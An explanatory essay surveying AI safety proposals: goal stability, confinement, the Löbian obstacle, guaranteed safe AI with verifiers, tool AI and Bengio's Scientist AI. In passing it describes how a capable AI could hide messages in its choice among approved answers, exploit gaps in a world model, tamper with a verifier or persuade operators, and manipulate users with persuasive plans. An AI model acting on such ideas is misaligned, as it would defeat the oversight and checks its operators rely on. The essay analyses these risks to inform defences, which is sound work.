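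A requirement can still be useful before anyone knows how to meet it. The American military demanded a nuclear weapon that would almost never go off by accident about a decade before Sandia's engineers had a convincing way to design one. The six steps also imply that passing a long list of tests isn't enough. Yudkowsky and colleagues do suggest a direction, which is to have the AI learn human values by watching people and asking them questions.

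None of this amounts to a method, and Allen's remark about routes has become more important since. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want to inspect what a system is searching for, but they don't explain how to identify a goal that nobody wrote down, and the most capable systems of the 2020s are neural networks whose goals come from training.

### Would a friendly AI stay friendly?

Boyles and Joaquin (2020) reply to Muehlhauser and Bostrom in *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, a short opinion column in *AI & Society*. They offer what they call a more natural but bleaker outlook, in which superintelligent AIs, if they ever arise, won't be that friendly in the end.

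This could happen if an AI starts with a good goal and later changes it. Yampolskiy and Fox, like Yudkowsky and colleagues, give the usual answer, which is a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI with a good goal would protect that goal for the same reason, much as the AI in the car factory would insist on green paint.

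This shows why an AI might not deliberately change its goal, but it could still do so by accident. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a million successive changes to its own code. If each change had a one-in-a-million risk of spoiling the goal, the AI would have only about a 37% chance of finishing with its goal intact. Some researchers have therefore looked for mathematical proofs that a goal will stay intact through such changes.

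The goal could also have been slightly wrong from the beginning. An AI would then protect its bad goal as firmly as Gandhi protects his good one in the story. Some people hope that a more intelligent machine would see its mistake and become more moral. Muehlhauser and Bostrom reply that intelligence can serve any goal, and that many people are clever and immoral, or slow and decent. Their reply establishes only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. How likely one is depends on how people build it.

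Boyles and Joaquin may be right, but their conclusion is a different kind of claim from the one they are answering. Muehlhauser and Bostrom hold that people need Friendly AI if they are going to build superintelligence. If Friendly AI cannot be achieved, that is a reason not to build superintelligence, but it does not reduce the need for Friendly AI if people do build it.

### Safety engineering in place of machine ethics

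Yampolskiy and Fox want to replace machine ethics with safety engineering. They complain that most papers on the ethics of machines, a category in which they include Friendly AI, do little more than argue over whether to install Kantian, utilitarian or some other human ethics. They want machines that are stable and safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain answers.

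Yampolskiy and Fox disagree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky less than it seems. They think a superintelligent machine could probably get round any rule or constraint that people impose, so it "must want to cooperate", with safe and stable goals from the start. They even use "Friendliness" as the technical term for this. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for something very close to it when they call ethical thinking a subject for engineering.

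Yampolskiy and Fox also suggest some practical measures, such as confining an early AI and asking it only "safe questions", whose possible answers people already know. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to develop and test, and exactly one of them works. If she picks at random, she will need four and a half years on average. If a confined AI correctly tells her which to try first, she needs three. If the AI is wrong or lying, she needs six, but the cure is still one that people invented and tested themselves. The answer takes only one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Yampolskiy and Fox regard confinement as a stopgap, and safe questions can't produce a cure that nobody has thought of.

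They also propose review boards like those for medical experiments. A board could allow work on a spellchecker and restrict or ban work that might lead to a general AI. The six steps leave out who decides whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead. A board would help with this because engineers can inspect a design, but an institution is needed to stop a project that fails the inspection.

### Teaching what nobody can specify

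Garfinkel's most interesting objection is that a machine might learn what people want even if nobody can state it precisely. The classic examples suggest that human preferences are too subtle to put into words easily, so a machine that follows them will be hard to build. But as Lempel and colleagues summarise his view, machine learning already produces subtle behaviour that nobody can specify precisely. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a pattern of pixels a face, yet trained systems recognise faces, and others have learned to fly helicopters.

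This seriously weakens the version of the argument based only on the impossibility of completely defining "harmful to humans", because examples might do instead of a definition. But the smile machine also learned from examples. Its training covered the laboratory and didn't settle what it should do when it could make a trillion pictures. Face recognition is an easier case, because the faces a system processes in use are mostly like those in its training and few of its mistakes do much harm.

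Language models have made the objection stronger, because they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of judgements about what is kind, unfair or dangerous. If you ask a current model whether people would be pleased to see the galaxy filled with tiny smiley faces, the answer will be no, with an explanation. Since about 2023, writers on AI safety have disagreed about what follows from this.

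Some think a model that reliably grasps what people mean removes much of the difficulty. The old examples depended on the gap between what people mean and what they manage to write down, and such a model seems to close it. Designers could have the model judge another system's plans, or make its judgement part of that system's goal.

Others reply that a system can understand a value without pursuing it. A con man, for example, has to understand well what his victims care about in order to cheat them. Yampolskiy and Fox made this point before large language models existed, about a test that a machine would pass by predicting people's answers to moral questions. They wrote that such tests measure "prediction power, not motivation to act on moral principles".

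The early texts partly support this reply. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a machine that destroys humanity while trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and remarked that the story shocks us only because we all know that destroying humanity would be unfriendly. He thought an AI might one day fully understand the judgements people make about such cases. The suggestion in 2010 that an AI could learn values by asking questions also assumes that it would understand the answers. So the early texts don't assume that machines would never grasp what people want, but they do present the complexity of human values as a large part of the problem, and language models have made that part look easier than it did.

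A model used as a judge must be more accurate the more widely the system it judges searches for plans. Suppose the judge wrongly approves only 1 harmful plan in 10,000. If a careless person submits one harmful plan, the judge will almost certainly catch it. But a system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about 100 that the judge approves. If one of those plans scores best on the rest of the system's goal, the system will choose it.

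A system that cared about people and one that could only predict what people would say might give the same answers to every moral question, so a model's good answers can't settle the dispute. The two would act differently when a harmful action served some other goal and they expected nobody to find out.

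## Proof for systems that act and change themselves

A search through many options can find ones that a fallible judge wrongly approves. A proof rules out such errors as long as its assumptions hold. The Mondex proof covered every possible sequence of payments. If engineers could prove something similar about a machine that chooses its own actions or rewrites its own code, they could trust it without predicting what it would do.

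### No checker works for every program

No checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever do some harmful thing, such as erasing a disk. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a checker for any behaviour that some programs show and others don't.

Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program is harmful. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on a copy of its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the answer is "harmless", the program erases the disk, and if the answer is "harmful", it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

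Engineers can accept this because they don't have to judge every program. They can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it shows to be harmless. The checker returns "don't know" for the sceptic's program, so they don't run it.

Engineers can also write a program so that the proof is easy. Suppose a lift's controller has a million lines of code, and the last instruction before the motor reduces any commanded speed above 2 metres per second to 2. The controller will never command a higher speed, whatever the other lines do. To prove this, engineers need only check that last instruction and show that no other code can reach the motor.

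Some software backed by much larger proofs has survived real attacks. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann cites the operating-system kernel seL4, which withstood testers' persistent attempts to break into real systems that used it, including a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

Learned systems are harder to prove things about because nobody wrote them with a proof in mind. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which a neural network had learned to add. An automated tool translated the network's method into ordinary code, and the researchers then proved that this code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The proof applies to the code, so getting the guarantee requires running the code in place of the network. This result is still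 far from a proof about a network that can hold a conversation.

### An agent that approves its successor

MIRI left ordinary program verification out of its 2014 agenda because, as Soares and Fallenstein explained, many people were already working on it. It instead took up the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself, which they called Vingean reflection. An AI that improves itself faces this problem whenever it designs a replacement. By Vinge's principle, the AI can't predict exactly what a more capable replacement will do, but it still has to decide whether to switch the replacement on.

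Soares and Fallenstein wanted to work out the theory before anyone built the machines. They recall that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves. Nobody could build that player, but it showed what practical chess programs were approximating. MIRI hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

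Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff worked on the successor problem in 2013, in a version where agents act only on proofs. Suppose that a machine controls a dam. It opens a gate only after proving that this is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It now designs a faster successor that also acts only on proofs in T. The machine would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
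2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The machine can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line looks even more innocent, but the machine can't prove it. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, trust between agents with the same axioms would mean being able to prove that the other's conclusions will be true, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way:

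*If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.*

T can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only when it can prove the statement anyway.

Löb's theorem follows from an older result by Kurt Gödel, that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Let T* be T with the added axiom "P is false". T* proves that T doesn't prove P, because otherwise P would be true. T* also proves that if T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T can't cause a contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction, T already proves P.

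If the machine could prove the second line for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates above a town. If T could prove "if it is provable, it is true" for every statement, it could also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system can prove this for every statement. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the machine, so it doesn't depend on the successor being cleverer or badly designed. An engineer who trusts T would approve the copy because she believes that whatever T proves is true. The machine also relies on T, since it acts on each theorem it proves, but it can't prove within T that whatever T proves is true.

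### Ways round the obstacle

The machine could use a stronger system than its successor. If its axioms are those of T plus the statement that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can approve only machines that use an even weaker system. A machine that starts with 100 such axioms, each added to the system that contains the previous ones, runs out after 100 generations. Each generation can prove less than its parent, even as it becomes faster and better informed.

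Alternatively, the machine could insist on seeing each proof before approving it. If the successor submits a proof that opening gate 3 is safe, the machine can check it line by line and reach the same conclusion in T, without relying on any general claim about what T proves. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one. The drawback is that the old machine must stay in place to approve every action, so it never hands over control.

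A reader's comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a forum post about this research, suggests keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest becomes very powerful. This compromise should make a proof easier, but the machine couldn't improve every part of itself.

Giving up certainty may also help. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. Small doubts would still add up over many generations.

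MIRI never turned any of this into a design for a working machine. At the end of 2020 it reported that another line of research, begun in 2017 and kept mostly private, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would now prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its agent-foundations researchers left later that year.

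This record doesn't show that the mathematics was wrong. The most capable AI systems turned out to be trained networks that don't prove anything before they act, so nobody has yet built a machine for which Löb's theorem is the main difficulty. The idea of checking each proof as it arrives has lasted better, and a more recent proposal depends on it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In most current practice, developers look for bad behaviour by testing a model and then correct what they find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider this inadequate for very capable systems. They point out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and that users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper's 17 authors, who include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers to provide a guarantee with a number attached,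 and they propose three components for producing one:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI then acts only through this gatekeeper. Nobody needs to understand the AI, which could be an enormous neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach may be much easier than making the network intelligible, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well. Another AI can search for the proofs, so people don't have to find them by hand. A few hundred lines of code written by people are enough to check a formal proof, so a bad proof from an untrustworthy AI fails the check.

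The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the scale runs from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would cover everything people might want in every context, but the paper also suggests much more modest ones, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens.

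### A tank that must stay below 50 degrees

Suppose an AI runs the heater on a chemical tank, and the specification requires that the temperature never exceed 50 degrees. Each minute the AI chooses low or high heat. The world model contains three facts. Low heat raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees in a minute, and high heat by at most 5. If a simple backup controller cuts the power, the temperature may rise up to 2 more degrees before it falls.

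The backup can therefore rescue the tank from any temperature up to 48 degrees. Before each minute begins, the verifier calculates how hot the tank could get under the AI's choice, and approves the choice only if the result is 48 degrees or less. Otherwise, the backup takes over until the tank is cooling and below 48 degrees.

| Temperature now | AI's choice | Hottest after one minute | Hottest if the backup then takes over | Verifier's decision |
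|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | High heat | 47 | 49 | Approve |
| 45 | Low heat | 47 | 49 | Approve |
| 45 | High heat | 50 | 52 | Reject; backup takes over now |

The proof is by induction, like the one for Mondex. If the tank starts at 48 or below, an approved choice leaves it at 48 or below, and a rejected choice hands control to the backup, which keeps the tank at 50 or below. This holds for any number of minutes, whether the AI is brilliant, broken or malicious.

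The online reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a design of this kind, known as a black-box simplex architecture, because the verifier needs to look only a step or two ahead. It has to show only that the backup can still recover, not that the AI's whole plan is safe.

The world model gives only upper limits on how hot the tank will get, and these can be true without being precise. A model that allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps for some things it can't, is a sound overapproximation. This one allows for a rise of 5 degrees under high heat even if the usual rise is 3, so it sometimes rules out a harmless choice.

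In real tasks, an AI that can choose among many approved answers could also hide a message in its choice. If a million delivery schedules would pass the check, picking one can carry about 20 bits of information. One remedy suggested in the same reply is to ask for a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This works better for a sum than for a schedule, and a weaker substitute in the reply is to limit the amount of choice.

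### When the model is wrong

The proof about the tank assumes, without showing, that high heat adds at most 5 degrees. If a faulty heater adds 9, the tank can go from 42 to 51 in one approved minute, even though the proof is still correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this doubt. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is one minute and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 99.86% for a day, but only about 59% for a year. This is one reason they suggest approving a system for a limited period and then checking it again.

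But somebody has to supply ε, and that is difficult when the system is clever. Engineers can measure how often a heater fails, but an AI that gains something from a hotter tank may steer towards conditions the model describes badly, and then ε depends on the AI. The paper warns that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, and recommends a monitor that compares the tank with the model's predictions and calls in the backup when the two disagree. The monitor would catch a rise of 6 degrees from 40 in time, but it would catch the rise from 42 to 51 too late.

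The tank's proof also assumes that the AI can only choose a heat setting, and can't rewrite the verifier or persuade an operator to unplug it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware, which the proofs had left out.

Andrew Dickson develops this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody has a proof about how a machine behaves in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the *Perseverance* rover on Mars in 2021, but this guaranteed only that the program was free of certain internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

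Dickson expects the most important dangers to be much harder to model than a landing. One of the proposal's examples is an AI that proves a given DNA sequence is unlikely to cause harm. In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, covered 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proofs would need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

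Agustín Martinez Suñe, who defends the approach, objects that it aims to limit the probability of harm and that Dickson is wrong to describe it as promising a failure rate of zero. Another defender, one of Dickson's readers, adds that a synthesiser could refuse a list of known pathogens without anyone simulating a body. Both points are fair, but the second defends a narrower claim, since a machine that refuses every listed pathogen might still make a new one.

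Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. The argument doesn't quite work, because an attacker needs only one plan that succeeds, while a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a network that no person can read, which would make it a poor basis for a guarantee.

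Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. A developer who relies on tests assumes, usually without saying so, that the world will resemble the tests. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models where engineers can build useful ones, but it doesn't show that they can build them everywhere.

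People are the hardest part to model. The proposal would treat a person's behaviour as a range of possibilities and require the system to be safe under all of them. That range may be small enough to be useful for a driver approaching a junction, but for someone reading a chatbot's advice it includes nearly everything a person could do, so hardly any message would count as safe. A commenter on the reply to critics asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI mustn't exploit it. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings when defending the method's feasibility, but dangerous general AI when defending its importance.

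### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, nine teams were working on methods for real applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

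That November, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought models would develop most of the skills he needed without his help. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, writes that £18 million moved to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

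According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, a planned second round of projects on physical systems won't go ahead, but the existing projects will run to their end. One project team, which studies the supply of medicines, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes. The team is still working with companies to build and test something they can use.

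Most of the new money is for cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices. A further call, which closes on 31 October 2026, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use.

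The programme has thus moved towards the kind of problem that Mondex and seL4 had already shown to be suitable for proof. A firewall handles messages, which a model can describe far more completely than it can describe a human body. Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. A verified firewall may keep an AI out of a power station, but it doesn't show that an AI the owners have put in charge of the station is safe.

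Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup, much as in the tank. The programme ends in 2027. She expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to read and understand.

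## Tool AI: the proposal to build advisers instead of agents

A more direct proposal than checking an AI's actions is to build only AI that gives advice. People would ask it for advice and decide for themselves what to do with it, so there would be no autonomous system to make Friendly.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a long 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky complained that the institute had published practically nothing on why an advanced AI would have to be an agent, and seemed to assume that it would.

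### Route-finding software

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. He describes such a program as following two instructions:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well.

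An agent follows the same first instruction, but its second instruction is to carry out the action. Karnofsky calls the adviser a tool. Unlike a toaster, it works out how to achieve a goal, but it leaves people to act on the answer.

Suppose that a driver asks for the quickest way to an airport:

| Route | Time | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 40 minutes | £6 |
| Through the town | 48 minutes | None |
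| Coast road | 55 minutes | None |

The program recommends the motorway. The driver doesn't want to pay the toll, so she changes a setting, and the program recommends the route through town. She knows that a street market has closed the town centre today, so she takes the coast road. The first P didn't account for the toll and D didn't include the market, but she corrected for both before the car moved. A driverless car with the first P and the same D would have taken the motorway.

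Karnofsky thought that programmers could build almost any software as a tool instead of an agent, because they can usually separate the calculation from the action. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which others had pictured as a goal-driven AI that people lock in a box and question. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no overall goal that deceiving the user could serve.

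He also expected an advanced tool to help with Friendly AI. Before anyone built an agent, researchers could ask the tool what an agent with the proposed goal would do.

### Plans too complicated to judge

Yudkowsky answered about a month later, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He accepted that an adviser might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was an obvious or easy one.

A driver can judge a suggested route because she understands roads. But the full explanation for a pawn move suggested by Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions, too many for a person to check. Yudkowsky also imagines an adviser that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer. Biologists couldn't confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold into the right shape, so they would have to trust the recommendation.

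This example is less damaging than it looks, because biologists could make the protein and test it on cells, then on animals, and then on a few patients. People can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. Checking is much weaker when nobody can try the plan on a small scale first, as with reorganising a country's economy, or when the harm would appear only after years.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* makes a similar point using the example of an adviser asked to prevent human suffering. Its list of plans might begin with hundreds of ways to kill everybody, since dead people don't suffer. Such a list would be useful because people would see that P, the measure the adviser was maximizing, was wrong and could correct it. But an efficient plan would probably look more like "implement this algorithm, fund that laboratory, send this e-mail to this politician". Nobody could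 tell from those steps whether the plan ended in a cure or a massacre, so people would have to rely on the adviser's summary.

### Deciding what to display

A summary of a complicated plan has to leave out nearly everything, so it needs a rule for what to include. Yudkowsky argues that any such rule brings back the problem of choosing a goal. In an example he borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The adviser reports, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient kills himself in despair. The disease is gone at no cost, as requested, and the report may even have been accurate.

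A rule that rewards an adviser for giving people accurate beliefs could produce a terrible result. A rule that rewards good results instead may lead the adviser to display something false because people would act well if they believed it. Armstrong considers a rule that scores a plan by whether people later agree that the summary was good, and notes that a plan to rewire their brains until they agree would score highly.

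In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky answers that the plan can be displayed by a fixed procedure that has no goal. Google Maps, for example, draws the best route as a line on a map without testing different drawings to see which one the driver will follow.

The disagreement depends largely on what the score measures. Suppose an adviser has found two plans for reducing a city's traffic:

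| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if people carry it out | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that people carry it out after seeing it | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that displaying it leads to success | 9% | 48% |

If P measures how well a plan works once people adopt it, the adviser displays plan A, and being persuasive does not raise a plan's score. If P measures what happens after the plan appears on the screen, the adviser displays plan B, and a more capable adviser would search for the plan people find hardest to refuse. Armstrong assumes something like the second score. He adds that such an adviser would avoid plans people are likely to abandon halfway and favour ones that keep them coming back for more advice.

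Programmers could remove much of the system's incentive to manipulate people by keeping to the first score and a fixed display. But the display could still leave out important effects. It might show a plan's cost, duration and effect on traffic but not that the plan would poison a river, because the programmers hadn't thought to include water pollution.

### The same parts inside

Yudkowsky's other main claim is that building a safe adviser takes much the same knowledge as building a safe agent. He compares Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in selling oranges couldn't help a company that sells bananas. He counts four components that Karnofsky names in his sketch but doesn't explain: one works out what the user wants, one predicts the consequences of actions, one finds good plans without examining every possibility, and one explains the result. An agent also needs the first three.

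The planning component alone is a serious problem. Karnofsky's sketch loops through all possible actions, which no real program could do. Yudkowsky points out that it took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner for open-ended problems would have to stop at a good plan, and which one it found would depend on its search method as well as on P.

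Karnofsky proposed learning by experiment, starting from AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's specification of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Programmers would build a workable approximation, have it print its plan, question it about the plan's effects, and adjust P, the parameter the plan was meant to maximize, until the plans looked safe. Other people or programs would then carry out the plan, and no one would automate more of the process until this had succeeded many times.

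Yudkowsky replied that this fails at the first step. AIXI predicts what its sensors will receive, and nobody knows how it represents the world that produces this input. Programmers could ask it for a plan that makes the sensors report a cured patient, but they would have no way to ask for one that cures the patient. The objection is strong against AIXI but weaker against language models, because people can ask them about patients in plain English. Still, an answer in plain English doesn't prove that the model's calculation was about patients.

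An adviser and an agent may contain nearly the same parts, but if an adviser's prediction is wrong, somebody has a chance to notice before anything happens. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in describing precisely what people gain by approving each suggestion. Armstrong thought an adviser would be slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". Both had a superintelligent machine in mind. The gain should be much larger for a weaker machine whose plans people can mostly follow.

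### Why people build agents anyway

Karnofsky had said that almost all software works as an adviser. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of the software that people notice. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone approving each change, because getting approval would be more trouble than it's worth.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern turns this into a general economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If people take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up the rest can never make the whole more than 1/h times faster. Say a loan decision takes ten minutes, five for a program and five for a clerk who approves the result. An infinitely fast program would only double the speed. If the program's share falls to three seconds, the clerk accounts for 99% of the time, and the bank has far more to gain from removing the clerk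 than from speeding up the program further.

"Advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, shows how the person's contribution can shrink. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the players, who were often not grandmasters, mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare the openings.

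Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than advisers, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and when to stop. A medical trial that can end early, for instance, often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Gwern offers as proof that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best adviser.

This proof is about performance, not safety. It also assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list, such as concentrating on one part of an image, take place inside the computer. A system could do all of those and still leave it to people to spend money or send e-mails. The economic argument is stronger, though Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents.

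Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents in a race for power. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security against such people. He didn't consider ordinary commercial motives, such as a loan company's wish to process applications faster than its rivals.

A program that only gives advice can still end up controlling things. Gwern notes that when enough drivers follow the same route-finding program, its recommendations change the traffic, and residents of Los Angeles and elsewhere have blamed such programs for making it worse. Although each driver can refuse the advice, nobody can approve its combined effect on traffic.

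### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, offered a different way to avoid building a single powerful agent. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI research could speed up enormously without any one system rewriting itself in pursuit of its own goal.

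This fits the economic argument better than Karnofsky's proposal, because the services can work without a person approving every step. The difficulty is in coordinating them. A company that wants a new factory needs services for design, purchasing and hiring, and somebody has to decide which to use and in what order. If the company leaves that to a program that chooses by expected results, the whole system is goal-directed even though none of the individual services is.

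### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the most developed recent version of the adviser proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and affect the world only by reporting probabilities.

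Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is. The inference machine averages over the theories in proportion to their probability, rather than relying only on the most probable one. Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. One theory, with a probability of 90%, puts the risk at 0.1%, and another, with a probability of 10%, puts it at 20%. The average is about 2.1%. A factory with a limit of 1% would therefore reject the process, although it would have approved it based on the more probable theory alone.

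The Scientist AI could also serve as a gatekeeper for other AIs. This resembles guaranteed safe AI, except that the gatekeeper would rely on an estimate of the probability of harm instead of a proof. The paper adds that the gatekeeper must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of the training that are meant to keep goals out of the Scientist AI. One is a distinction between facts and claims. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text by people who lie, flatter or want to survive. The Scientist AI's data would record that a certain person wrote "this tonic cures baldness", and training would push it to explain why the person wrote that. One possible explanation is that the tonic works, and another is that the writer sells it.

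The other feature is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts about banks come true could learn to announce that a bank will fail, because frightened customers would then withdraw their money and make it fail. The Scientist AI would train only on a fixed set of past data, so it would get no reward for causing a bank to fail. A later version could learn from the failure, but only as one more event to explain.

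Yudkowsky was right that accuracy doesn't always determine which forecast to display. If publishing a 90% chance of failure makes the chance 90%, and publishing 5% makes it 5%, both forecasts are accurate. The 2026 paper leaves this choice to separate code, with the remaining goal written as rules that people can audit, for example to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm.

### A limit on dangerous predictors

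The main result of the 2026 paper is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than a set amount to the risk of some specified harm even with the safety check in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that training might start from can be grouped by the size of their errors. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

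Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards harm.

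The paper presents the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ only as an illustration. The number is so small because it assumes independence, which the theorem does not. If one predictor in a million has a flaw that makes it overlook the same kind of manipulation every time, R is at least one in a million, however many replies the harm requires. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem when one crash could disable several safeguards at once.

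The proof takes a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. Nobody can calculate either in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small. The paper also specifies what a method for sorting facts from claims must achieve but doesn't provide one, and it leaves the experiments for later.

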